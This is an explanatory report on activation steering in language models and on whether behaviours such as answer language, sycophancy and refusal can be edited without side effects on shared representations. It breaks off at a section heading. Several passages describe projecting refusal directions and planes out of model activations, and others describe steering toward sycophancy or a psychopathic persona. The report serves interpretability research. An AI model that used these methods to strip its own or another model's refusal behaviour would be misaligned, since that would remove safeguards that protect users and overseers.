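# Whether steerable behaviours in language models can be separated from the representations they share with other abilities

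## What it means to separate a behaviour from a shared representation

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes as it runs. For example, a researcher can use it to make a model that normally replies in English reply in Chinese, without retraining the model or asking for Chinese in the prompt. The steered model may still do arithmetic and recall historical dates as well as it did before. It may also have become worse at both, because the edit disturbed numbers that the model uses for arithmetic or history as well as for choosing a language.

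Language models reuse their internals, so changing one behaviour may have side effects. A *shared representation* is any part of those internals that more than one behaviour or ability uses. *Entanglement* is the condition in which changing one behaviour also changes another behaviour or an ability. Developers who want to make a model flatter its users less, or change how it talks about itself, would like to know beforehand whether the change will make something else worse.

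In this report, a *behaviour* is a tendency visible in a model's output, such as answering in Chinese or agreeing with the user. A *capability* is something a model can do when asked, such as solving a sum, whether or not it usually does it. A model can easily have a capability that its usual behaviour doesn't show. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that telling a model to think "step-by-step" greatly improves its scores on many tests. The instruction contains no information about the task, so the model already had the capability and wasn't using it. This difference can also mislead anyone who tests an edited model. A model that now answers in Chinese will fail an exam if the marking program looks for English words, even if it has lost no capabilities.

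### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers called the *activation*. The activations pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which uses them to compute an update to them. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

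In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a token's list of numbers instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and "writes" to it by adding. The stream does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. It is a convenient place to intervene because every later layer has access to whatever a researcher adds there.

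A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property of the text or the answer varies. To find how much of the property an activation contains, we multiply the activation, number by number, with a vector of length 1 that points along the line, and add up the products. The result is the dot product, or the reading along that direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. It lists several counterexamples to the strong form, including two language models that place the days of the week on a circle. Steering needs only the weak form, but researchers then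 have to check whether each behaviour has a direction in each model.

The result of the check can depend on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes, which are simple tests trained to predict a property from an activation, were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A behaviour may therefore seem impossible to isolate only because the researcher's description of it doesn't match how the model represents it.

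*Superposition* occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so once features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. When two directions overlap, an edit along one also shifts the reading along the other.

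Crowding alone forces only a little overlap between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classical lower bound on the largest overlap in a set of features, which is about 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Much larger overlaps need another explanation, and one candidate is that the features are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a stylised model with five features in three dimensions: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The three hand-game features interfere with one another, as do the two coin features, but features from different games do not. If behaviours follow this pattern, an edit should do most of its unintended damage to whatever is related to its target.

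### Adding a direction and projecting one out

The simplest way to find the direction of a behaviour is to subtract averages. A researcher collects examples with the behaviour and examples without it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The *difference-in-means direction* is

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

For the Chinese case, the two sets could be the same questions with Chinese answers in one and English answers in the other. The subtraction cancels what the sets have in common and keeps every average difference between them, including unintended ones. If the Chinese answers also happen to be more formal, v contains some formality, and steering with it will make the model more formal. This side effect comes from the examples and is weak evidence of how the model is organised.

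Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The steered continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced *contrastive activation addition*, which averages over hundreds of pairs. The researcher writes multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. The model processes each question twice, once with each letter at the end. The researcher subtracts one activation from the other at the position of the letter and averages the differences over all the questions. Because the two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, very little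 else affects the average.

*Steering* then means adding the vector back while the model runs:

h' = h + αv,

where h is the activation at some layer, h' the edited activation, and α a number that sets the strength and the sign. In contrastive activation addition the vector goes in at every token after the user's prompt. With a direction for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, and α = 2, Llama 2 7B praised a plan to eat only dessert at every meal. With α = −2 it advised a balanced diet. Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger multipliers made the text itself worse, and they limited the range for that reason.

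α means little on its own, because activations differ in size between layers and between models. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activation at that layer to get the *dose*. At a dose of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer.

The other basic intervention takes a direction away. *Ablation* is the removal of a component, and its simplest form projects a direction out of the activation. For a vector v of length 1,

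h' = h − (h·v)v.

The term h·v is the reading along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount, so the new reading is always zero. Addition instead moves the activation by the same step whether the behaviour is absent or already at full strength. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the strength of the behaviour after steering then depends on the starting activation.

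Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour, while projecting it out tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A model might have several routes to the same behaviour. Adding the direction for one route would then produce the behaviour, but projecting that direction out would not stop it.

### A toy example

Let b be the direction for a behaviour, such as answering in Chinese, and let c be the direction for a capability, such as carrying a quantity from one step of a sum to the next. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. Suppose the activation equals c. Its projection onto c is then 1, and a later layer needs that value to finish the sum. Its projection onto b is 0.3, solely because the two directions overlap.

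Adding 4b raises the reading along c to 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, more than double the right value. Projecting b out instead leaves c − 0.3b, whose reading along c is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91.

| Edit | Reading along b (behaviour) | Reading along c (capability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 |
| Add 4b | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Add 8b | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Subtract 4b | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Project b out | 0 | 0.91 |

The harm from addition grows without limit as the dose increases, while the harm from projection is bounded. Projection changes the reading along c by 0.3 times the reading along b, which can never exceed the length of the activation. Repeating the projection has no further effect. Even if the activation had started as c + 5b, with much more of the behaviour, projection would have left the same c − 0.3b and the same capability reading of 0.91. Bounded harm can still be large, however. With a cosine of 0.9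 instead of 0.3, projection would cut the capability reading from 1 to 0.19.

A *cross-effect* is the change in one behaviour when someone steers or removes another. The unwanted change in a capability is measured the same way. *Selectivity* is the size of the intended effect divided by the size of the largest unintended one. In the toy example, adding 4b moves the behaviour reading by 4 and the capability reading by 1.2, a ratio of about 3.3. Projection moves them by 0.3 and 0.09, which is the same ratio, because selectivity in this example always equals 1 divided by the cosine. A larger dose therefore doesn't change the selectivity, but it increases both effects until the unintended one is large enough to make the sum come out wrong.

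Shi and colleagues give the general version of this arithmetic. A linear reading is the sum of a signal, cross-talk from every other active feature in proportion to its overlap, and a remainder. Once 4b is added, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is 1.2.

Real models differ from the toy in several ways, some of which make steering less harmful. The toy assumes that the later layer reads along c, but a real layer could read along a slightly tilted line at right angles to b, namely (c − 0.3b)/0.91. Along that line the reading is 1 before any edit, 1 after adding 4b, and 1 after projecting b out. The edits then do no harm, although b and c overlap as much as before. No layer can avoid every overlap like this once features outnumber dimensions, but it might well avoid the important ones. The cosine between two directions therefore cannot settle whether steering along one damages the other, and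 somebody has to make the edit and measure the effect. The cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses one that corrects for correlations in the representation space, and under which independent concepts tend to be nearly at right angles.

Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete information by writing the negative of what they read. Layers after the edit may therefore erase part of an added vector. They may also write back what a projection removed.

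Layers are also non-linear, which can help or hurt. Shi and colleagues consider three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only one feature is active, the other two readings are negative, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference completely. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active. Steering switches on a feature that would often be off otherwise, so it could move a model from the first case to something like the second.

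Non-linearity also means that the effect of steering need not be proportional to its strength. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a psychopathic one, while also varying the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. On their account, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the persona, and the probability of a matching answer follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat, then steep, then flat again. A slight change in strength near the steep part flips the behaviour. Damage to a capability could plausibly follow a similar curve, in which case a test at a single low strength would miss it.

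### Four meanings of "separable"

Researchers who call a behaviour separable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a probe can detect the behaviour in the activations without confusing it with other properties. This is little evidence that the behaviour can be controlled separately. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels and place successful decoding well below successful intervention, because a network may contain information that it never uses. Lee and colleagues describe a theoretical link between decoding and intervention. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch showed that reading a concept with a probe and changing it with an added vector can be described by the same geometry. However, their proof applies only to the last layer, and the steering experiments above intervened in earlier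 layers.

A stronger claim is that one can steer the behaviour with little cross-effect. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the ideal, in which moving an activation any distance along one attribute's direction leaves the probability of every "causally separable" attribute unchanged. Causally separable attributes are roughly those that can vary independently of the first. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the same ideal geometrically, saying that steering can be lossless if the directions of such concepts are at right angles. Experiments can only measure how far a given edit at a given strength falls short of this ideal, and only for the side effects that the experimenter thought to test.

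Another claim is that the behaviour can be removed without harming the model's capabilities. For example, the model might stop answering in Chinese but still do arithmetic as well as before. The reverse claim is that a capability can be damaged while the behaviour stays intact, as when a different edit leaves the model answering in fluent Chinese but getting its sums wrong. The study of brain injuries explains why such a model is valuable as evidence, even though few people would want to use it.

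Neuropsychologists speak of a *single dissociation* when an injury impairs one function and spares another. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that this does not prove the functions are separate, because a mild general impairment will affect the harder task first even if both tasks depend on the same mechanism. A *double dissociation*, which Damasceno credits to Hans-Lukas Teuber, requires a second injury with the reverse pattern. The classic example is injury to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and injury to Wernicke's area, which impairs comprehension.

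The same logic applies to language models. Suppose one edit stops a model from answering in Chinese but leaves its arithmetic at 90% correct, while a second edit leaves its Chinese intact but cuts arithmetic to 40%. These results cannot both come from a single quantity, such as general damage, that lowers both scores as it rises. The second edit hurt arithmetic more, so it must have caused more general damage, and it should then have hurt Chinese answering at least as much as the first edit did. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) proves a general version of this argument for measures of visual awareness. If one measure rises between two conditions while another falls, they cannot both be increasing functions of a single source.

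Either result alone leaves the single-quantity explanation open. If removing Chinese answering spares arithmetic, the arithmetic test may have been too easy to detect the damage. The second edit rules this out, because the same test does detect the damage from that edit. The argument also does not require a side effect of exactly zero, which no test could establish. The pattern would still hold if the first edit lowered the arithmetic score from 92% to 90%.

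Some researchers already use the method on language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to attention, the component that moves information between tokens, produced different language symptoms from damage to the feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. A double dissociation cannot prove that two functions are located in separate places. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that the classical interpretation rests on the long-disputed assumption that the mind is built from modules, and *Systemic neuropsychology* cites work in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks with no strongly separate parts. This limitation matters less to someone editing a model than to a theorist of the brain, because two functions can share most of their neurons and still be separable in practice, as long as each can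 be edited without affecting the other.

One proposal is that behaviours form a hierarchy, in which surface habits such as the language of an answer are separable and deeper abilities such as reasoning are entangled. This hypothesis predicts that editing surface habits will affect other behaviours only slightly, while editing deeper abilities will disrupt many of them.

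## Evidence from geometry: how far the directions for different behaviours overlap

If behaviours form a hierarchy, the directions for surface habits should overlap little with other directions, while those for deeper abilities should overlap a lot. Directions are easy to compare because the comparison requires only recorded activations and no steering. But the comparison is useful only if the overlap between two directions helps predict the effects of editing one of them.

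### Comparing single directions

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|).

A negative cosine, down to −1 for opposite directions, means that adding one vector partly subtracts the other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. If real models behaved like the toy example with b and c, making a model more concise would make it sound less expert.

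Real side effects can be much smaller than the cosine suggests. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, so the toy arithmetic would predict a side effect 60% as large as the intended effect. But steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. That result covers a single pair of traits, whereas *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects over many pairs and found that cosine explained at most 19% of the variation.

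A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model represents two behaviours separately. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. Independent concepts have been found to lie nearly at right angles under a corrected inner product, but Lee and colleagues recount that other researchers weakened this finding by pointing out that random concepts do too.

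The cosine also depends on how the researcher extracted the directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven training prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats, yet no format steered clearly better than the others. A cosine of 0.07 between vectors for two different behaviours therefore can't show that the model represents them separately, because two usable vectors for the same behaviour can have a cosine that low.

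High cosines can also be misleading. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy with warmth, two traits that a developer might want to separate. Some training examples that were meant to show only one of the traits showed both. Even after the directions were made perpendicular, hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic. Part of the measured overlap therefore probably came from the examples, and better examples might reduce it without any change to the model.

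### Comparing subspaces

A behaviour may vary along several directions, and a single cosine then leaves out most of that variation. The alternative is to represent each behaviour as a *subspace*, such as the plane spanned by two directions, and compare the subspaces.

*Principal angles* extend the idea of an angle to this case. For two planes, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other. The second is the angle between the lines perpendicular to those two, each within its own plane. The *overlap score* is the mean of the squared cosines of these angles. It is 0 when every line in one plane is perpendicular to every line in the other, and 1 when the planes are identical.

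Suppose the cosines are 0.8 and 0.2, which correspond to angles of about 37 and 78 degrees. The overlap is

(0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34.

A vector chosen at random from one plane therefore keeps, on average, 34% of its squared length when we project it onto the other. Planes that overlap in different ways can have the same score. Two planes with both cosines at 0.58 also have an overlap of 0.34, but they partially share every direction, while the planes in the example nearly share one direction and are almost unrelated in the other. Projecting out the nearly shared direction could remove most of the overlap in the example, but no single direction would be enough in the other case.

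Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. An overlap of 0.1 or more is therefore far above chance, though it may still come from the choice of examples.

### Overlap between topics within refusal and sycophancy

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared such planes in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested whether the overlap predicted cross-effects. They studied refusal and sycophancy, splitting each by topic and treating every topic as a separate behaviour. They therefore compared sycophancy about maths with sycophancy about history, but never sycophancy with refusal.

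Their procedure had five steps:

1. For each topic, they placed the same request in two prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it, and subtracted the activations at the last token.
2. They stacked these differences in a table, subtracted the average difference, and applied *singular value decomposition*. This method finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of next greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on.
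3. They looked for directions tied to the model's final decision. The *decision margin* is the log-probability of one fixed answer minus that of its alternative, such as refusing and complying. After pooling all topics, they took the two directions most correlated with this margin as the *decision subspace* and projected it out of the differences.
4. They kept the two strongest remaining directions for each topic as its plane, and computed the overlap between planes.
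5. While the model ran on new prompts, they projected out one topic's plane and measured the change in the decision margin on every topic.

Two details affect what the results mean. Because of the subtraction in step 2, the planes describe how the contrast varies between examples, not the average contrast that ordinary steering adds. In step 5, the researchers removed planes that still contained the decision signal, although the overlap score excluded it.

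Sharma and colleagues report that the shared decision signal inflated the raw overlap between topics. But for refusal, removing the signal lowered the mean overlap only in Llama-3-8B, from 0.83 to 0.67. The mean rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.33. All of these values are hundreds of times higher than the overlap of random planes.

Removing one topic's plane was not selective. In Llama-3-8B, it changed the margin on that topic by 4.06 on average and the margin on the worst-affected other topic by 4.61, giving a selectivity (the ratio of the two) of 0.88. Selectivity was 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.97 in Mistral-7B. Removing random planes had effects at least 147 times smaller, so projection alone does not explain the result. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, removing more directions per topic made the intervention less selective. The intended effect was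 1.75 times the average unintended effect with one direction removed, 1.13 times with two and 0.82 times with three. The third direction increased the unintended effects but not the intended one. Weakening the projection reduced both effects, but the unintended effect remained at least as large as the intended one, much as with a smaller dose in the toy example.

Removing the plane for sycophancy in one subject also affected the other subject asymmetrically. In Gemma-2-9B, the planes for sycophancy about maths and about science had an overlap of 0.84. Removing the maths plane changed the margin on science questions by −3.15, which reduces the odds of a sycophantic answer by a factor of about 23. Removing the science plane changed the margin on maths questions by +0.25, a slight increase in sycophancy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference.

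Sharma and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to *decision coupling*, the angle between a topic's plane and the decision subspace. A plane at a smaller angle should influence the answer more directly. In the refusal data, removing a plane strongly affected another topic mainly when the two topics' planes overlapped and the removed plane also lay close to the decision subspace. Removing a plane that overlapped heavily with others but lay at a large angle to the decision subspace usually had little effect on other topics.

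The explanation fits some of the sycophancy data. In Llama-3-8B, the maths and science planes lay within about 11 degrees of the decision subspace and changed the margins on other topics by more than 6 on average. The plane for matters of opinion lay 32 degrees away and changed them by 1.5. Gemma-2-9B fits less well, as these averages from Sharma and colleagues' measurements show:

| Plane removed (Gemma-2-9B, sycophancy) | Smallest angle to decision subspace | Mean overlap with other topics | Mean change in margin on other topics |
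|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 44° | 0.37 | −7.5 |
| Geography | 47° | 0.38 | +1.5 |
| Science | 72° | 0.64 | +0.5 |
| History | 74° | 0.57 | −2.3 |
| Maths | 79° | 0.60 | −3.2 |

The opinion plane had the lowest overlap and by far the largest effect, while the science plane had the highest overlap and the smallest effect. The opinion plane's closeness to the decision subspace could explain its large effect, but the geography plane was nearly as close, and its effect was a fifth as large and in the opposite direction. The angle to the decision subspace can't explain the asymmetry between maths and science either, because the maths plane was further from that subspace than the science plane.

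Across all the refusal topics, the correlation between overlap and the size of the cross-effect was also modest, at 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different trend. In several of the larger models, planes at larger angles to the decision subspace produced bigger cross-effects, which is the reverse of the main result. Overlap and decision coupling are therefore reasonable warning signs of cross-effects, but neither reliably predicts them in a new model.

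The study's results are good evidence that sycophancy is hard to remove from one subject at a time, but much weaker evidence that removing it would disturb some other behaviour. Sycophancy on every topic involves the same decision, whether to agree with the user, and it would be odd if a model used entirely different machinery to make that decision for maths and for science. The researchers also did not measure any capabilities.

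### One shared axis for several kinds of sycophancy

A model's sycophancy might come in several kinds that share some directions and differ in others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Gotta Catch them all*. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and had the model respond to each in four roles: a warm person who wants harmony, a flatterer who wants approval, an anxious person who avoids conflict, and a neutral person.

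The raw activations were almost useless for comparing the roles. Any two roles in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, because most of the activation represented the situation. The researchers therefore subtracted the neutral role's activation in each situation and compared the remaining shifts. At layer 18, the average shifts had a cosine of 0.87 for warmth and conflict avoidance, 0.75 for warmth and flattery, and 0.63 for flattery and conflict avoidance.

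Principal angles showed that the leading directions of the three subspaces were nearly identical, with cosines close to 1.0. These directions accounted for about 40% of the variance in the shifts, and the three kinds of sycophancy differed along directions with less variance. A difference-in-means vector for sycophancy would mostly capture the shared axis, so it should raise or lower all three kinds together. A developer who wanted to stop the flattery but keep the warmth would need the lower-variance directions, which are harder to estimate.

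Linear probes distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Since each role had its own prompt, the probes might have detected only the prompts. Jain and colleagues checked this by removing the role descriptions, so that only the situations suggested the kind of sycophancy. Probes trained on the new activations were still 96.7% accurate at layer 18, though they may have relied on differences in how the situations were worded.

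Although the three kinds of sycophancy were clearly separated, removing their directions gave little control over the behaviour. Adding eight of the flattery directions to a neutral run at layer 18 reproduced 98% of the flattery shift. But projecting the directions for any of the three kinds out of a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of deleting the layer's entire output, even at the most sensitive layer. The model could apparently produce the same behaviour in other ways. The kinds were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, where projection did almost nothing. Projection had its largest effect at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues have not yet tried to steer the model from one kind of sycophancy to another, which would directly test whether the kinds are separable in practice.

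### Geometry as a predictor of reliable steering

Researchers have had more success using geometry to predict whether steering will work as intended. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat with contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all test questions, with the proportion ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

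Two properties of the training examples predicted these differences. One was *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. The other was how cleanly the examples with the behaviour separated from those without it along the steering direction. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours that scored higher on either measure.

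For the most steerable behaviours, an individual difference was about twice as long as the averaged steering vector, which corresponds to a typical cosine of roughly 0.5 between the two. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, a cosine below about 0.25, because the individual differences pointed in such varied directions that they largely cancelled out in the average. No single direction describes what changes between the examples of such a behaviour, so adding one vector everywhere will push some activations the wrong way.

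*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the result to six models and 38 sets of questions. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups of examples. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model.

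They also built artificial activations in which they knew the feature's true direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the estimated vector matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had almost no correlation with the maximum overlap between features (−0.01). A high ratio therefore suggests that the researcher has found the right direction, but not that only the intended behaviour depends on it. Both studies measured only the intended effect, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that better separation could make steering stronger while harming fluency or other tasks. Both studies are also correlational, and nobody has yet changed a model's geometry to test whether steering becomes more reliable.

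### Interaction between directions at right angles

Preferring directions with little overlap has some theoretical support. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) analyses activations that are weighted sums of feature directions, and derives a bound on how far intervening on one feature can distort the output. The distortion is small when the directions are almost at right angles.

Overlapping directions could be made perpendicular before steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports an attempt to do this for personality traits, including agreeableness and openness. The projection reduced the overlap between traits but made steering much weaker, evidently because much of the steering effect came from the part of the vector that the traits shared. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they split overlapping planes into shared and unshared parts. Removing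 the shared part affected both topics, while removing an unshared part often had a more specific effect.

Steering along one direction can change a later reading along another, even when the two are perpendicular. Let b and c be perpendicular unit vectors, and let an activation have a reading of 0 along b and 0.8 along c. Suppose a later layer adds the two readings, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the result to the reading along c. Without steering, 0.8 − 1 is negative, so the reading along c stays at 0.8. If we add 4b before that layer, the result is 4 + 0.8 − 1 = 3.8, which raises the reading along c to 4.6.

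*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of interaction in real models. Removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly activations elsewhere in the network aligned with the other. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, *representational independence*, under which removing either direction must leave alignment with the other unchanged across a set of layers.

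## Experiments on the language a model answers in

The language a model answers in is probably the easiest behaviour to change without disturbing others. The boiling point of water is the same in English and in Chinese, so a model could compute the content of an answer first and then express it in a particular language. Editing only the second step would then leave the content intact.

### Meaning shared across languages

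Models seem to represent meaning partly in the same way across languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave four models 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. The activations for a sentence and its translation were clearly more alike than those for two unrelated sentences, but only in the middle layers, where the cosine similarity between translations rose above 0.8.

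In some models, however, the shared region favours one language. Wu and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to turn its activations into next-token probabilities. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its activations between layers 17 and 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2, whose training data is mostly Chinese, passed through Chinese-like states when it read English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear intermediate language.

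Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that these English-like states occur mainly for nouns and verbs, and much less for grammatical words such as "the" and "and". Their frequency also depends on the model. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B.

They also tested whether a fact and its language simply add up. Suppose the activation for "The capital of Canada is" consists of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and the activation for the Dutch version consists of the same Ottawa part and a part for Dutch. A blend with a proportion p of the Dutch activation is then

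p(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − p)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + p·Dutch + (1 − p)·English.

Blending activations in this way mixes the languages without weakening the representation of the fact. It changed the language of the output, and accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages. This is good evidence that language and content are roughly additive, at least for simple facts.

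Schut and colleagues also built steering vectors for topics, such as animals, from text in several languages. The vectors built from English text worked best, even when the model was writing in French or German. If topics had a language-neutral representation, the source language should have made little difference. English may therefore be harder to separate from content than other languages.

The shared region also suggests a safe way to switch languages. If a sentence lies closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences in the other language, the smallest edit that changes the language should mostly preserve the meaning. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tried this edit, and it worked at least as well as a difference-in-means vector in most of the models they tested. They judge a switch by whether the text is in the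 right language, is well formed and has the right meaning. A steered model can easily meet the first standard and fail the other two.

### The language axis in seven models

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models from four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, and collected about 1.32 million replies. The experiments covered the language pairs English-Chinese, English-Spanish and Chinese-Spanish.

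To find the axis for a pair of languages, Srivastav ran each model on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences and their translations and recorded the activation at the last token. *Principal component analysis* then found the 150 directions along which these activations varied most. From these, Srivastav chose the direction on which the two languages lay furthest apart relative to the spread within each language. The steering formula was

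h' = h + αΔd,

where d is the axis, with length 1, and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. With α = 1, the edit moves an average English activation to the place on the axis where the average Chinese one lies.

A large enough edit in any direction might make a model change language, so Srivastav also added random vectors of the same length. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, with α = 5, the language axis raised the proportion of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector. When the prompts were in Chinese, steering along the axis lowered the proportion to 0.001, while a random vector left it at 0.866, close to the unsteered 0.890. The effect in this model therefore depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size. The control separated direction from size less clearly in some larger Qwen models, where random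 vectors also switched many replies from Chinese to English.

No single layer controls the language of the answer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best between layers 17 and 23, but steering from English to Spanish worked in two separate regions, layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The best layers differed in other models, but in all four of the larger models that Srivastav tested at every layer, steering gave complete control in both directions between English and Chinese at some combination of layer and strength.

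Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it. Srivastav counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and did not repeat itself heavily. These are the proportions of successes over all the layers and strengths tested for English and Chinese:

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | 0.288 | 0.518 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.147 | 0.462 |
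| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.066 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.137 | 0.365 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.209 | 0.345 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.464 |

The two models tested on English and Spanish showed the same preference for English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

An ablation experiment suggests a reason. Srivastav moved every activation to the midpoint between Chinese and English along the language axis. In Qwen 3.5-2B with Chinese prompts, this edit had little effect in the early and middle layers, possibly because later layers restored the missing information. At the last layer, 24, it cut the proportion of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back to English, its default language, when it lacks a clear signal for Chinese. The axis is therefore useful for controlling language, but the result does not prove that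 it is the model's only representation of language.

If English is the default, the table may overstate how well steering towards English works, because some replies would count as successes only because the edit disrupted the signal for Chinese. The random-vector results in the larger Qwen models support this suspicion, and Qwen 3.5-9B has by far the widest gap in the table.

Strong steering in late layers also made the text collapse into repetition. This happened in all 20 combinations of model, language pair and direction that Srivastav tested at full depth, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the network. In nearly every case, the model's choice of tokens also became less varied. High scores in these layers mean little, because a test that counts Chinese characters gives a perfect score to a reply that just repeats one Chinese phrase. *Compositional Multilingual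 and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) used a score that also required a relevant answer. Language steering at the latest layer tested scored close to zero in all four of the paper's models.

### What happens to the content

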